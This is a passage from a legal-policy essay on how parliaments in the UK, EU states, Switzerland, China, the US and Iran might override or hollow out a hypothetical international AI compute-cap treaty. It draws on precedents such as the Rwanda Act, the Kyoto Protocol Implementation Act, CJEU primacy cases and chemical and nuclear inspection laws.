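Both bills gave the EU months of warning, and the Lords can normally delay a bill by about a year even if the Commons insists. The EU used that time well, but it had a large advantage over A because the UK depended heavily on trade with the EU. Customs paperwork can also resume a month after it lapses. A would have the same warning of a British Act that lifted the compute cap, but it might not have the same leverage, and a developer could buy chips while the Lords debated.

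Parliament did pass the third measure, the Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024. The government wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. In November 2023 the Supreme Court held this unlawful, because Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they would be in danger. The government then signed a treaty with Rwanda that added safeguards (the one the Lords objected to) and asked Parliament to declare Rwanda safe. Section 2 of the Act required officials and courts to treat Rwanda "conclusively" as a safe country. Section 1 declared that international law does not affect the validity of an Act, and defined international law to include the European Convention on Human Rights and the Refugee Convention.

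Courts could still hear compelling evidence that Rwanda was unsafe for a particular person. They could also declare the Act incompatible with the human rights convention, but the Act would still apply. Under section 5, only a minister could decide whether to obey an interim order from the European Court of Human Rights.

The UN's refugee and human rights chiefs asked the government to reconsider. Labour won the July 2024 election and cancelled the scheme before courts had to decide the Act's scope. A handful of people had gone to Rwanda voluntarily, and nobody had been sent by force. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 repealed the earlier Act. Rwanda has since brought an arbitration claim for payments it says the UK still owed under the treaty.

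The Rwanda Act shows how Parliament could override a limit without openly lifting it. Parliament could leave a compute cap in place but require British judges to treat any run as below the cap if the developer has certified that it is. An international tribunal would still count the computation actually used.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The bill would require ministers to seek an international agreement. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step towards such an agreement.

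ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines artificial superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can disable or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system, or intentionally deployed or operated one, could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, a court would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed.

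A separate offence covers AI systems that carry out AI research largely on their own, and it might affect developers sooner than the main ban. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI development might soon involve little or no human work.

If the UK ratified the hypothetical treaty, the Sobel bill would not be enough to implement the treaty's compute cap. The bill would require ministers to monitor computing power and the providers they designate to keep a register of customers, but it would not make a training run an offence merely because of its size. The bill might also cause a problem under the existing EU–UK trade agreement, because its inspectors could demand access to AI systems and records that might include source code protected by Article 207. The UK would then need to rely on one of the agreement's exceptions.

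Under section 32's duty to negotiate, the Secretary of State "must seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition with inspections, enforcement and measures to induce other countries to join. The draft gives this task to the Home Secretary, although the Foreign Office usually leads on treaties. Section 33 would require the minister to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year. Section 35 would require an annual report to Parliament on the negotiations, the first of which must include the government's objectives. The Sanders–Casar bill in Congress would likewise make it American policy to seek such agreements.

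The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel presented it. It called a ban the wrong approach but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back it and to pursue an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The Commons listed the bill for a second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. Bills of this kind rarely become law because they need government support and parliamentary time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

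Burnham has since begun to do part of what the bill would require, though he has no duty to. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. G20 leaders would sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which contrasted the plan with Trump's dismissal of the need for international guardrails. The compact falls well short of the prohibition in section 32. If it is only a political commitment, as most G20 texts are, ministers will not have to lay it before Parliament under the 2010 Act.

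### Canada's attempt to enforce the Kyoto Protocol

A Canadian statute suggests how section 32 would work under a less willing government. In Canada, too, ministers ratify treaties and the legislature must make any changes to domestic law. Since 2008 the federal government has normally put treaties before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, but only as a matter of policy. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, held that the federal Parliament cannot implement a treaty on matters that belong to the provinces. The federal government could probably justify a compute cap as criminal law or as a matter of national concern, but a province that wanted data centres might challenge it.

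Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. In 2006 the Conservatives formed a minority government that did not intend to meet the target. The opposition parties together held more seats, and in June 2007 they passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which began as a private member's bill from Pablo Rodriguez, a Liberal. It required the environment minister to publish a climate plan each year to "ensure" that Canada met its obligations, and the cabinet to make the regulations needed to meet them. The Act authorised no spending, because a private member's bill could not do so without ministers' agreement.

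The government published a plan in August 2007 that openly fell short of the target. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked the Federal Court to order compliance. In 2008 Justice Robert Barnes refused. He accepted that a court might step in if the minister published no plan, but held that judges could not assess whether a plan was good enough, because that meant weighing economic and scientific policy. Parliament had created its own system of reports and reviews, so he left it to Parliament to hold ministers to account. An appeal court agreed in 2009, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

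Canada's Conservatives won a majority in May 2011. That December they gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, while the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act was still in force. In June 2012 they repealed the Act through a budget bill, much as members of Congress attach treaty overrides to must-pass bills. Daniel Turp, a law professor and former MP, argued in court that the Act had forbidden the withdrawal. The judge ruled against him in July 2012, finding that the Act had not removed the government's prerogative power to leave a treaty. The withdrawal took effect 16 days before the target's five-year period ended, so Canada was no longer a party when the time came to count its emissions.

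The timing would be less useful to a state leaving a compute cap, because Kyoto set a target for a five-year average, while the cap would apply to each run. A would therefore keep its claims over earlier breaches. The court's reasoning applies more easily. If a British minister held no meetings, a judge could see that section 33 had been broken, just as Barnes could have seen that there was no plan. But "must seek to secure" leaves far more to ministers' judgement than "ensure" did. A judge would be very reluctant to rule that a minister had made the wrong offer to China, or had made the right one without enthusiasm, so a hostile minister could probably satisfy the bill with two short meetings and a report each year.

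A later British government might be able to withdraw even from a treaty that came out of those talks. The Supreme Court held in *Miller* (2017) that ministers needed an Act of Parliament to start leaving the EU, because leaving would remove a whole source of domestic law. Ministers could argue that withdrawing from a compute treaty does not need an Act, because it would leave the implementing Act unchanged. If Parliament repealed that Act after the withdrawal, A could no longer claim a breach.

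Sobel and his supporters could make section 32 harder to evade by adding steps that a court can check, such as a deadline for presenting a draft treaty to other governments and a rule that ministers may not withdraw from the resulting treaty without an Act. The Kyoto statute had no such withdrawal rule. A hostile majority could still repeal these provisions, but it would have to do so before its ministers could give notice of withdrawal, and other governments would know about the vote in advance.

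## The European Union, continental Europe and China

While the United Kingdom belonged to the European Union, British judges had to set aside any Act of Parliament that conflicted with EU law. In 1990 they suspended part of the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 that barred Spanish-owned fishing boats from the British register. Judges in the 27 member states still have this duty, so a national parliament in the EU cannot effectively override the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI. It is less certain that judges would stop the EU's own legislature from overriding a treaty.

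### Whether a national parliament can override the AI Act

EU law prevails over conflicting national statutes, even later ones, a principle lawyers call primacy. The European Court of Justice set it out in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, had refused to pay an electricity bill, arguing that Italy's 1962 nationalisation of the electricity industry breached the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. The Italian Constitutional Court had just held that the nationalisation law prevailed because it was newer. The European Court disagreed. It held that the member states had limited their own sovereign powers, and that Community law would mean something different in each country if later national statutes could displace it.

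*Simmenthal* (1978) arose after Italy charged an importer for health checks on French beef. At the time, Italian judges were supposed to refer conflicts between Italian statutes and European law to the Constitutional Court. The European Court of Justice ruled that every national court must itself immediately set aside a conflicting statute, whether the statute is older or newer than the European rule. The statute remains in force for cases that EU law does not cover.

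This rule protects the AI Act because it is an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models normally apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. If the French parliament exempted developers based in France "notwithstanding" the AI Act, a French judge would have to disregard the exemption. France also could not protect a developer by telling French regulators not to enforce the duties, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them itself. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

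A stricter French law might fail as well. According to its preamble, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it authorises them to. A French compute cap could conflict with that aim, even though a state may normally set a limit below the one in a treaty. The French government would answer that the Act generally excludes research and development before release, which is when training happens, but nobody has tested the question in court.

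The Commission can also sue a member state. It sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and then takes the state to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines if the state ignores a judgment. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disregarding a December 2020 ruling on asylum. A fine that comes three and a half years after the ruling is much too late for a training run that lasts 90 days. The Court can issue urgent orders while a case is pending, and in October 2021 it fined Poland €1 million a day for defying such an order about a disciplinary chamber for judges.

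Some constitutional courts accept the primacy of EU law only within limits. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Commission opened a case against Germany and closed it after the German government affirmed that EU law comes first. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went further in October 2021. In a case brought by the prime minister, it held that parts of the EU's founding treaty conflicted with the Polish constitution. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that Poland had breached EU law.

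A constitutional court that wanted to resist EU rules on frontier models would probably rely on national security, which the founding treaty leaves to each member state. But the AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a parliament that authorised a huge training run for a purely military model would probably not be overriding the Act.

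### Whether the EU can override its own treaties

Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states. The Court of Justice ranks these agreements above regulations and directives but below the EU's founding treaties. If the EU were state B and had accepted the compute cap, a later EU regulation permitting larger runs would therefore be invalid. In principle, this protects A better than American or British law does.

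In practice the Court often declines to review whether an EU law complies with a treaty. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping groups argued that a directive on pollution from ships breached the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Court said it could review EU legislation against a treaty only if the EU was bound by the treaty, the treaty's "nature and broad logic" allowed it, and the provisions were unconditional and sufficiently precise. The Convention failed this test because it mainly governs relations between states and gives ship operators few rights.

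A rule that no developer may train a model above a stated number of operations is precise enough for EU courts to enforce, but they might still decline to do so. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), the European Court of Justice refused to test an EU decision on textile imports against World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, partly because the courts of the EU's main trading partners did not enforce those rules either. If only European judges enforced them, EU negotiators would have less room to bargain than their counterparts. The same reasoning could apply to a compute cap agreed with the United States, whose courts would apply a later Act of Congress over the treaty. The comparison is imperfect, since WTO rules leave more to negotiation than a fixed cap would.

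The parties to a treaty can also rule out review by domestic courts in advance. The EU–UK trade agreement bars anyone from invoking it directly in those courts, so a British developer could not use its source code clause there to challenge an EU audit law. A should ask for an AI treaty to include a clause that lets people invoke it directly in domestic courts.

The challenger must also be entitled to sue. Member governments and EU institutions have two months to ask the Court to annul a regulation, but a private person must show that it affects him or her individually. In 2021 the Court dismissed a case by families from several countries who wanted stronger EU climate targets, on the ground that climate change affects everyone. A citizen who feared an oversized AI model would have the same difficulty, and would do better to sue in a national court, which can ask the Court whether the regulation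 is valid.

### The law that postponed parts of the AI Act

The EU's legislature has already changed the EU's AI rules since the EU joined an AI treaty. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union approved the Council of Europe's AI convention on behalf of the EU in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). (The Council of the European Union is made up of ministers from the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe.) Article 3 of the decision says that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May. On 8 July its legislature, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed a large part of the Act.

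The postponed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. For uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, they had been due to start in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union said that technical standards were late, some national authorities did not yet exist, and keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. They also said that the law would not reduce protection. None of its 47 recitals, which set out its reasons, mentions the convention.

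Under EU law, the legislature did nothing unusual, since it may amend its own regulation. The postponement cannot breach the convention's detailed provisions because the convention is not yet in force. But the EU has ratified it, so it already has a duty to act with good-faith restraint toward the other signatories.

An EU court once enforced this interim obligation. By December 1993 the Community had ratified the European Economic Area agreement, which would remove tariffs with Austria on 1 January. On 20 December its Council imposed a 4.9 per cent duty on gearboxes from an Austrian car-parts factory. In *Opel Austria* (1997), the Court of First Instance annulled the duty because a company could rely on a treaty that the Community had ratified and that was about to take effect. The postponement of the AI Act is much harder to challenge in court. The convention has no date of entry into force,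 few of its provisions are precise enough for a company or citizen to rely on, and a delay that ends on a fixed date does not defeat the convention's purpose.

The answer could change if the convention took effect before the postponed duties did. If it entered into force on 1 April 2027, a company could spend the next eight months selling software that ranks job applicants without setting up the risk management system that the AI Act will require. Another party could say that this fell short of the convention's duty to mitigate AI risks (Article 16). It could add that the EU had told the Council of Europe it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act, which was not yet fully operating.

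The EU would have a reasonable defence. Its data protection and anti-discrimination laws already apply to recruitment software, and the AI Act's bans on the most harmful practices are in force. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the convention as a global baseline and EU law as a higher standard. If so, the legislature can remove some protection from EU law without falling below the baseline.

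A longer-lasting exemption is harder to defend. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. An applicant rejected by unchanged software in 2030 might have no more protection than in 2027, unless a public authority uses the software, in which case other deadlines apply. Even so, the convention leaves parties so much choice in how to meet their obligations that a breach would be difficult to prove, and EU judges would probably find Article 16 too imprecise a basis for annulling anything.

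The postponement hardly affects frontier developers. It covers only Chapter III of the Act, while the duties for general-purpose models are in Chapter V, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise systems built on these models, and banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people.

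A compute cap would leave much less room for a delay of this kind. If a treaty cap applied from January and the EU postponed its own cap by 16 months because the measuring standards were late, the first training run above the treaty cap would breach the treaty, even if the reasons for the delay were as good as in 2026.

### The European Parliament's votes

The directly elected European Parliament shares the power to pass EU laws with the Council. Most important treaties also need its consent, but it cannot amend the text. On 11 March 2026 it approved the Council of Europe convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Four months later it voted for the omnibus, so its members evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

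The Parliament has since gone further, calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times reported that members wanted the EU to take a leading role and voted 405 to 133 in favour, with 60 abstentions. The request was part of a resolution mostly about AI in elections and public administration. The resolution is not binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*. In April 2026, the agenda for the European Parliament's *Interparliamentary Committee Meeting on the institutional aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already included a possible AI convention as a topic for talks with national parliamentarians.

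The European Parliament cannot open negotiations; the Council must authorise them, usually on the Commission's recommendation. The nuclear model is also ambiguous, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them, whereas a compute cap would restrain the leading states too.

The nuclear treaty is a useful guide to who might sign. EU member states joined it individually, not through the EU, although Euratom, the European nuclear community, helps to inspect civilian nuclear material. For the AI convention, however, the Council of the EU concluded that only the EU should join, because the subject overlapped so much with the AI Act. The three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe members will therefore probably come from outside the EU, for example from Norway or Switzerland. The Council of the EU left open who should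 join future AI agreements, to be decided case by case.

Whether national parliaments could override the compute cap would depend largely on who joins the treaty. If the EU concludes it, Article 216(2) and the primacy of EU law would prevent any national parliament from overriding the cap. If member states join alone because the cap concerns national security, each country's constitution would determine whether its parliament can override it. The EU and its member states might also join together, in which case every member state would have to ratify the treaty. Several national parliaments had still not approved the EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada nine years after it was signed.

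### France, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland

Under Article 55 of the French constitution, a duly ratified and published treaty prevails over any Act, provided that the other party also applies it. French courts took some time to enforce this against Acts passed after the treaty. The highest civil court did so in 1975, when the coffee importer Jacques Vabre challenged a 1966 tax that conflicted with the 1957 Community treaty. The highest administrative court followed in 1989, in *Nicolo*.

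If France had accepted the compute cap on its own, a French judge could therefore set aside a later Act permitting larger runs, provided that the cap's wording could be applied without further legislation. A developer might still win by showing that A was no longer keeping to the cap. If A answered the French Act by letting its own developers exceed the cap, it might give French judges a reason to stop applying the treaty. Restricting chip sales would be a safer response. The French constitution ranks above treaties in French courts, so a constitutional amendment could override the cap. The ordinary amendment procedure requires both houses to agree and then a referendum or a three-fifths vote.

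The Netherlands protects treaties even more strongly. Article 94 of its constitution forbids courts to apply a statute that conflicts with treaty provisions "binding on all persons", which covers provisions precise enough for a judge to apply. Dutch courts can therefore enforce these provisions against Parliament, even though they may not review whether an Act of Parliament violates the constitution.

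A Dutch case about smoking suggests how courts might treat a law that conflicts with an AI treaty. A World Health Organization treaty requires states to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor public places. In 2011 the Dutch government exempted small, owner-run cafés from its smoking ban. An anti-smoking group sued, and in 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the exemption, although the treaty was addressed to states and left them some choice of measures. A compute cap is more precise than that duty, so if the Dutch legislature exempted small developers from one, a court could well strike down that exemption too. The smoking exemption came from a government decree, but Article 94 of the constitution applies equally to Acts of parliament.

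In Germany a treaty needs an Act of consent and then has the same rank as that Act, so parliament can override it with a later Act. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed this in December 2015, in a case about a tax treaty with Turkey. The treaty exempted income that German residents earned from work in Turkey. In 2003 parliament decided to grant such exemptions, "notwithstanding the treaty", only if the taxpayer proved that the other country had taxed the income or waived its right to tax it. A couple who had not supplied this proof challenged their tax bill.

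The court upheld the law. It reasoned that the constitution's general openness to international law does not make every treaty a limit on parliament. Voters elect each parliament for a fixed term, so it must be able to revise what an earlier one decided. The judges added that the German parliament has no power to terminate a treaty, so without the power to override one, it might be unable to undo an earlier parliament's choice. They accepted that Germany could still be in breach of its obligations to Turkey.

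Justice Doris König dissented. She would have weighed democracy against the rule of law in each case, and allowed an override only where parliament had a strong enough reason and no milder option. Germany could have renegotiated or terminated the tax treaty, and it did terminate it in 2009, a few years after passing the override. Under her approach, a German Act lifting the compute cap would fail if Germany could have used the 12-month exit clause. It might survive if a state outside the treaty was about to build something dangerous and 12 months was too long to wait. Under the majority's approach, the Act would prevail in both cases.

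If the EU had concluded the same treaty, German judges would instead have to set the Act aside, because EU law ranks above ordinary German statutes.

Switzerland, which is not in the EU, normally lets treaties prevail but makes an exception for deliberate overrides. In 1973 the Federal Supreme Court heard the case of Schubert, an Austrian whom the authorities had refused permission to buy land in Ticino. An 1875 treaty gave Austrians the same property rights as Swiss citizens, but a newer Swiss law restricted land purchases by people living abroad. The court held that a later law prevails if parliament knowingly accepted the conflict, and found that it had. B's "notwithstanding" clause would satisfy this test. The court has since excluded human rights treaties from the *Schubert* practice and, in 2015, the Swiss agreement with the EU on free movement. A compute cap would not obviously qualify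 for either exclusion.

Swiss voters can also contradict a treaty through a popular initiative that amends the constitution. In 2014, 50.3 per cent approved immigration quotas that were incompatible with the free movement agreement. Parliament was supposed to implement the quotas, but in 2016 it preserved the treaty by passing only a mild preference for local jobseekers. In 2018, about two-thirds of voters rejected a proposal to place the constitution above most treaties.

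### China

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress both ratifies treaties and makes most of the laws that might contradict them. It has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The constitution gives it the power to ratify and abrogate treaties and important agreements, while the State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates them. A 1990 law requires ratification for several kinds of treaty, including any whose terms differ from existing Chinese law. A treaty that capped compute and provided for foreign inspectors would probably need ratification.

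China's constitution does not specify whether a treaty or a statute prevails, but some statutes set a rule for their own subject. The Civil Procedure Law gives priority to treaties, except for provisions on which China has made a reservation. The Civil Code of 2020 omitted a similar rule that earlier civil legislation had contained. In 2002, the Supreme People's Court told judges hearing trade cases against the government to prefer any reasonable reading of a domestic law that fits China's treaties, a form of consistent interpretation. None of these rules would settle a conflict between a treaty's compute cap and a later AI statute. A treaty partner could ask for a clause in China's implementing law that gives the treaty priority, though the Standing Committee could later repeal it.

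China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 fills only part of the gap. It provides that China performs its treaty obligations in good faith, that treaties must not conflict with the constitution, and that carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. Officials could cite the last provision to turn away an inspector, but it would not excuse China under international law.

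The Communist Party directs China's legislature, so the Standing Committee is very unlikely to pass a law that undermines a treaty the leadership wants to keep. Its members occasionally resist. In April 1999 an amendment to the highway law failed by a single vote, but the committee passed a revised version that October. That dispute was about a fuel tax, so it is weak evidence that members would defy the leadership over a security treaty.

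If the leadership itself turned against the compute cap, it would not need to pass a law openly contradicting it. A ministry could quietly approve a larger run, or officials could ignore one. The executive would then be in breach, but A would have no published Act to protest against. An open override is still possible when the leadership wants to make a public point. On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee unanimously passed a national security law for Hong Kong. The UK called it a clear and serious breach of the 1984 Joint Declaration, the treaty in which China had promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy. China replied that the matter was internal. The authorities had announced the plan in May but published the full text only when the law took effect, late on 30 June.

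Other governments had months to study the British bills on Northern Ireland before Parliament could pass them. China might give a treaty partner a few weeks' notice, and the partner might not see the wording in time to object. Hong Kong is an imperfect comparison, because China regards the city as its own territory and the Joint Declaration provides no inspectors or tribunal, both of which a compute treaty could include.

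The table below assumes that the cap is in force and precisely worded, and that the new Act permits runs above it "notwithstanding any international agreement". Whatever the courts decide, the state or the EU still owes full compliance to A.

| Who passes the Act | Rank of the cap | Does the Act protect the developer in domestic courts? |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament of an EU member state, when the EU concluded the treaty | Above national statutes | No |
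| EU legislature, when the EU concluded the treaty | Above EU regulations | No if the Court of Justice agrees to review the Act, but it may decline |
| France, under its own treaty | Above statutes | No, unless A has stopped applying the cap |
| Netherlands, under its own treaty | Above statutes | No |
| Germany, under its own treaty | Equal to statutes | Yes |
| Switzerland | Normally above statutes | Probably, because parliament departed from the treaty knowingly |
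| China | No general rule | Almost certainly |
| United States | At most equal to federal statutes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No domestic effect without an Act | Yes |

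## Statutes that restrict inspection and verification

A legislature can undermine the compute cap while leaving it in force, by passing a law that stops foreign inspectors from checking whether developers obey it. B could then truthfully say that it was still a party to the treaty and that its own law still forbade oversized runs. But A would not know whether B's developers were obeying that law, and A had accepted a limit on its own developers partly because it expected to be able to check B's.

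A law restricting inspection breaches the treaty if it withholds access that B promised. But it looks less serious than a law permitting oversized training runs, and B can usually give a respectable reason for it, such as protecting military secrets. The United States has restricted inspections in the Act that implemented a treaty, and Iran has restricted them during disputes over sanctions and after a war.

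### The American chemical weapons statute

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and commercial plants, mostly to check what the plants have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. According to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it must vote within 12 hours.

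Congress implemented the convention through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which it passed that October as part of a spending bill. Much of the Act helps inspectors, for example by setting a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day for anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection. But three provisions restrict the access that the United States had promised.

Section 307 lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility if he decides the visit "may pose a threat" to national security. The convention gives no government such a veto. The section's wording covers both routine and challenge inspections, though critics mostly discussed it as a way to block challenge inspections. It remains in force as 22 U.S.C. § 6727.

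Section 304(f)(1) forbids anyone to send a sample collected during an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. Inspectors bring their own equipment and seldom need an outside laboratory, but when they do, its analysis could be decisive. American officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory to the inspectors. In *Still Rudderless*, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson doubted this would work, because the OPCW had not accredited the laboratory and other governments would distrust an American analysis of an American sample.

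Section 402 reduces the number of plants that must declare their activities by exempting mixtures containing less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and industry now uses in large quantities. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on a threshold of 30 per cent. Under that agreement, a plant handling a mixture that was 60 per cent phosgene would have had to declare it, but Section 402 exempts the mixture from both declaration and routine inspection.

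In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Smithson writes that members of Congress argued that inspections could expose national security and confidential business information, and calls these concerns false. The Act reflects the concerns by requiring the President to report each year on possible industrial espionage by inspectors and by letting companies seek compensation from the government for trade secrets that inspectors divulge. The ban on exporting samples began as a condition that the Senate attached when it approved the convention. Smithson writes that the chemical industry had not asked for the exemptions. According to Tucker, the Clinton administration accepted the legislation as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification.

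Even before the Act passed, Senator Pete Domenici warned that other countries would follow the United States in refusing inspections. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998) recorded the same concern that October. Smithson reported in 1999 that two countries had told the OPCW's head, José Bustani, that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad, and by 2001 Tucker reported that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the exemptions. This is fairly good evidence that the Act influenced other governments, but both writers wanted Congress to remove the exemptions, Smithson relied partly on anonymous interviews, and neither identified a finished foreign statute.

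The effect of the President's veto is harder to judge because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first four years, and apparently none has since, so no President has had one to refuse. Tucker argued that the United States would be badly placed to object if Iran blocked an inspection on similar grounds. The veto may therefore have discouraged the United States from requesting one, although Tucker also suggested other reasons, such as reluctance to reveal intelligence or fear of a retaliatory request.

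Some of the problems inspectors had were not caused by the Act. Russia and South Korea repeated, almost word for word, American arguments against tagging munitions, but they were copying how American officials behaved during inspections. European states refused further inspections in 1999 because the United States had not yet declared its industrial plants, which it did only in May 2000, three years late. The delay was a failure to implement the convention and would have caused the same trouble even if the Act had contained no exemptions.

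The Chemical Weapons Convention is a close parallel to an AI treaty because its inspectors also visit private companies with valuable secrets. The parallel is weaker for samples, because a good laboratory can identify a chemical from one sample, while AI inspectors may need to compare records from several data centres to determine how much computation a developer used to train a model.

### Iran's inspection laws

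Iran is a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement under that treaty lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect declared nuclear sites. A second agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors short-notice access to undeclared sites. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, a political commitment, Iran applied the protocol provisionally and accepted extra monitoring, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

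The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enrichment, but it kept admitting inspectors on the same terms. Iran had therefore abandoned the limits before its parliament acted against the inspections, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the American withdrawal from those of the later statute.

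Iran's parliament passed its law in December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The law ordered the government to produce at least 120 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 20 per cent and to install more advanced centrifuges. If the other parties to the 2015 nuclear deal did not restore Iran's banking links and oil sales within two months, the government also had to end all inspections beyond those in its safeguards agreement. Officials who refused to carry out the law could face punishment. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy.

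On 23 February 2021 inspectors lost the protocol's short-notice access and the additional access under the deal, though they could still visit declared sites. Two days earlier the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had negotiated a temporary arrangement under which the cameras would keep recording and Iran would store the recordings, then hand them over if sanctions ended. Members of parliament objected that this violated their law and voted to refer Rouhani to the judiciary. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran over unexplained traces of uranium, Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency later reported that it could no longer keep track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

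Most of the 2020 law did not contradict a binding treaty, since Iran had only applied the protocol provisionally and the deal was a political agreement. The main exception concerned Iran's duty to give the IAEA early design information about new nuclear facilities, which the agency maintains Iran could not drop on its own. Britain, France and Germany urged Iran not to carry out the law and responded mainly by holding talks on reviving the deal. Parliament's grievance was the American withdrawal, and it wanted the sanctions that followed lifted. But Rouhani's opposition to the law and the temporary arrangement with Grossi suggest that the government would probably have kept more of the inspections if parliament had left it free to negotiate.

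In 2025 Iran's parliament went further and voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's board had declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations on 12 June. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later struck three nuclear sites. Members voted for the law on 25 June, a day after the ceasefire, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran vetting body okays bill suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog*. *President Pezeshkian enforces law to suspend cooperation with U.N. nuclear watchdog* (2025), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, reports 221 votes in favour. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July.

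The Iranian law ordered the government to "immediately suspend all cooperation" with the IAEA (The Washington Times, 2025) and required outside inspectors to get approval from the Supreme National Security Council. Jago News reported that cooperation would resume only once the council was satisfied that nuclear sites and scientists were safe, and once Iran had assurances about its right to enrich uranium. The law included no concrete steps for carrying out the suspension, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog*.

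Iran did not leave the treaty. The day after Pezeshkian signed the law, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote in a post that Iran remained committed to both the treaty and its safeguards agreement, and that cooperation would go through the council (The Irish Times, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025). But the safeguards agreement has no clause that lets Iran suspend it, so this law, unlike most of the 2020 law, contradicted a treaty that bound Iran.

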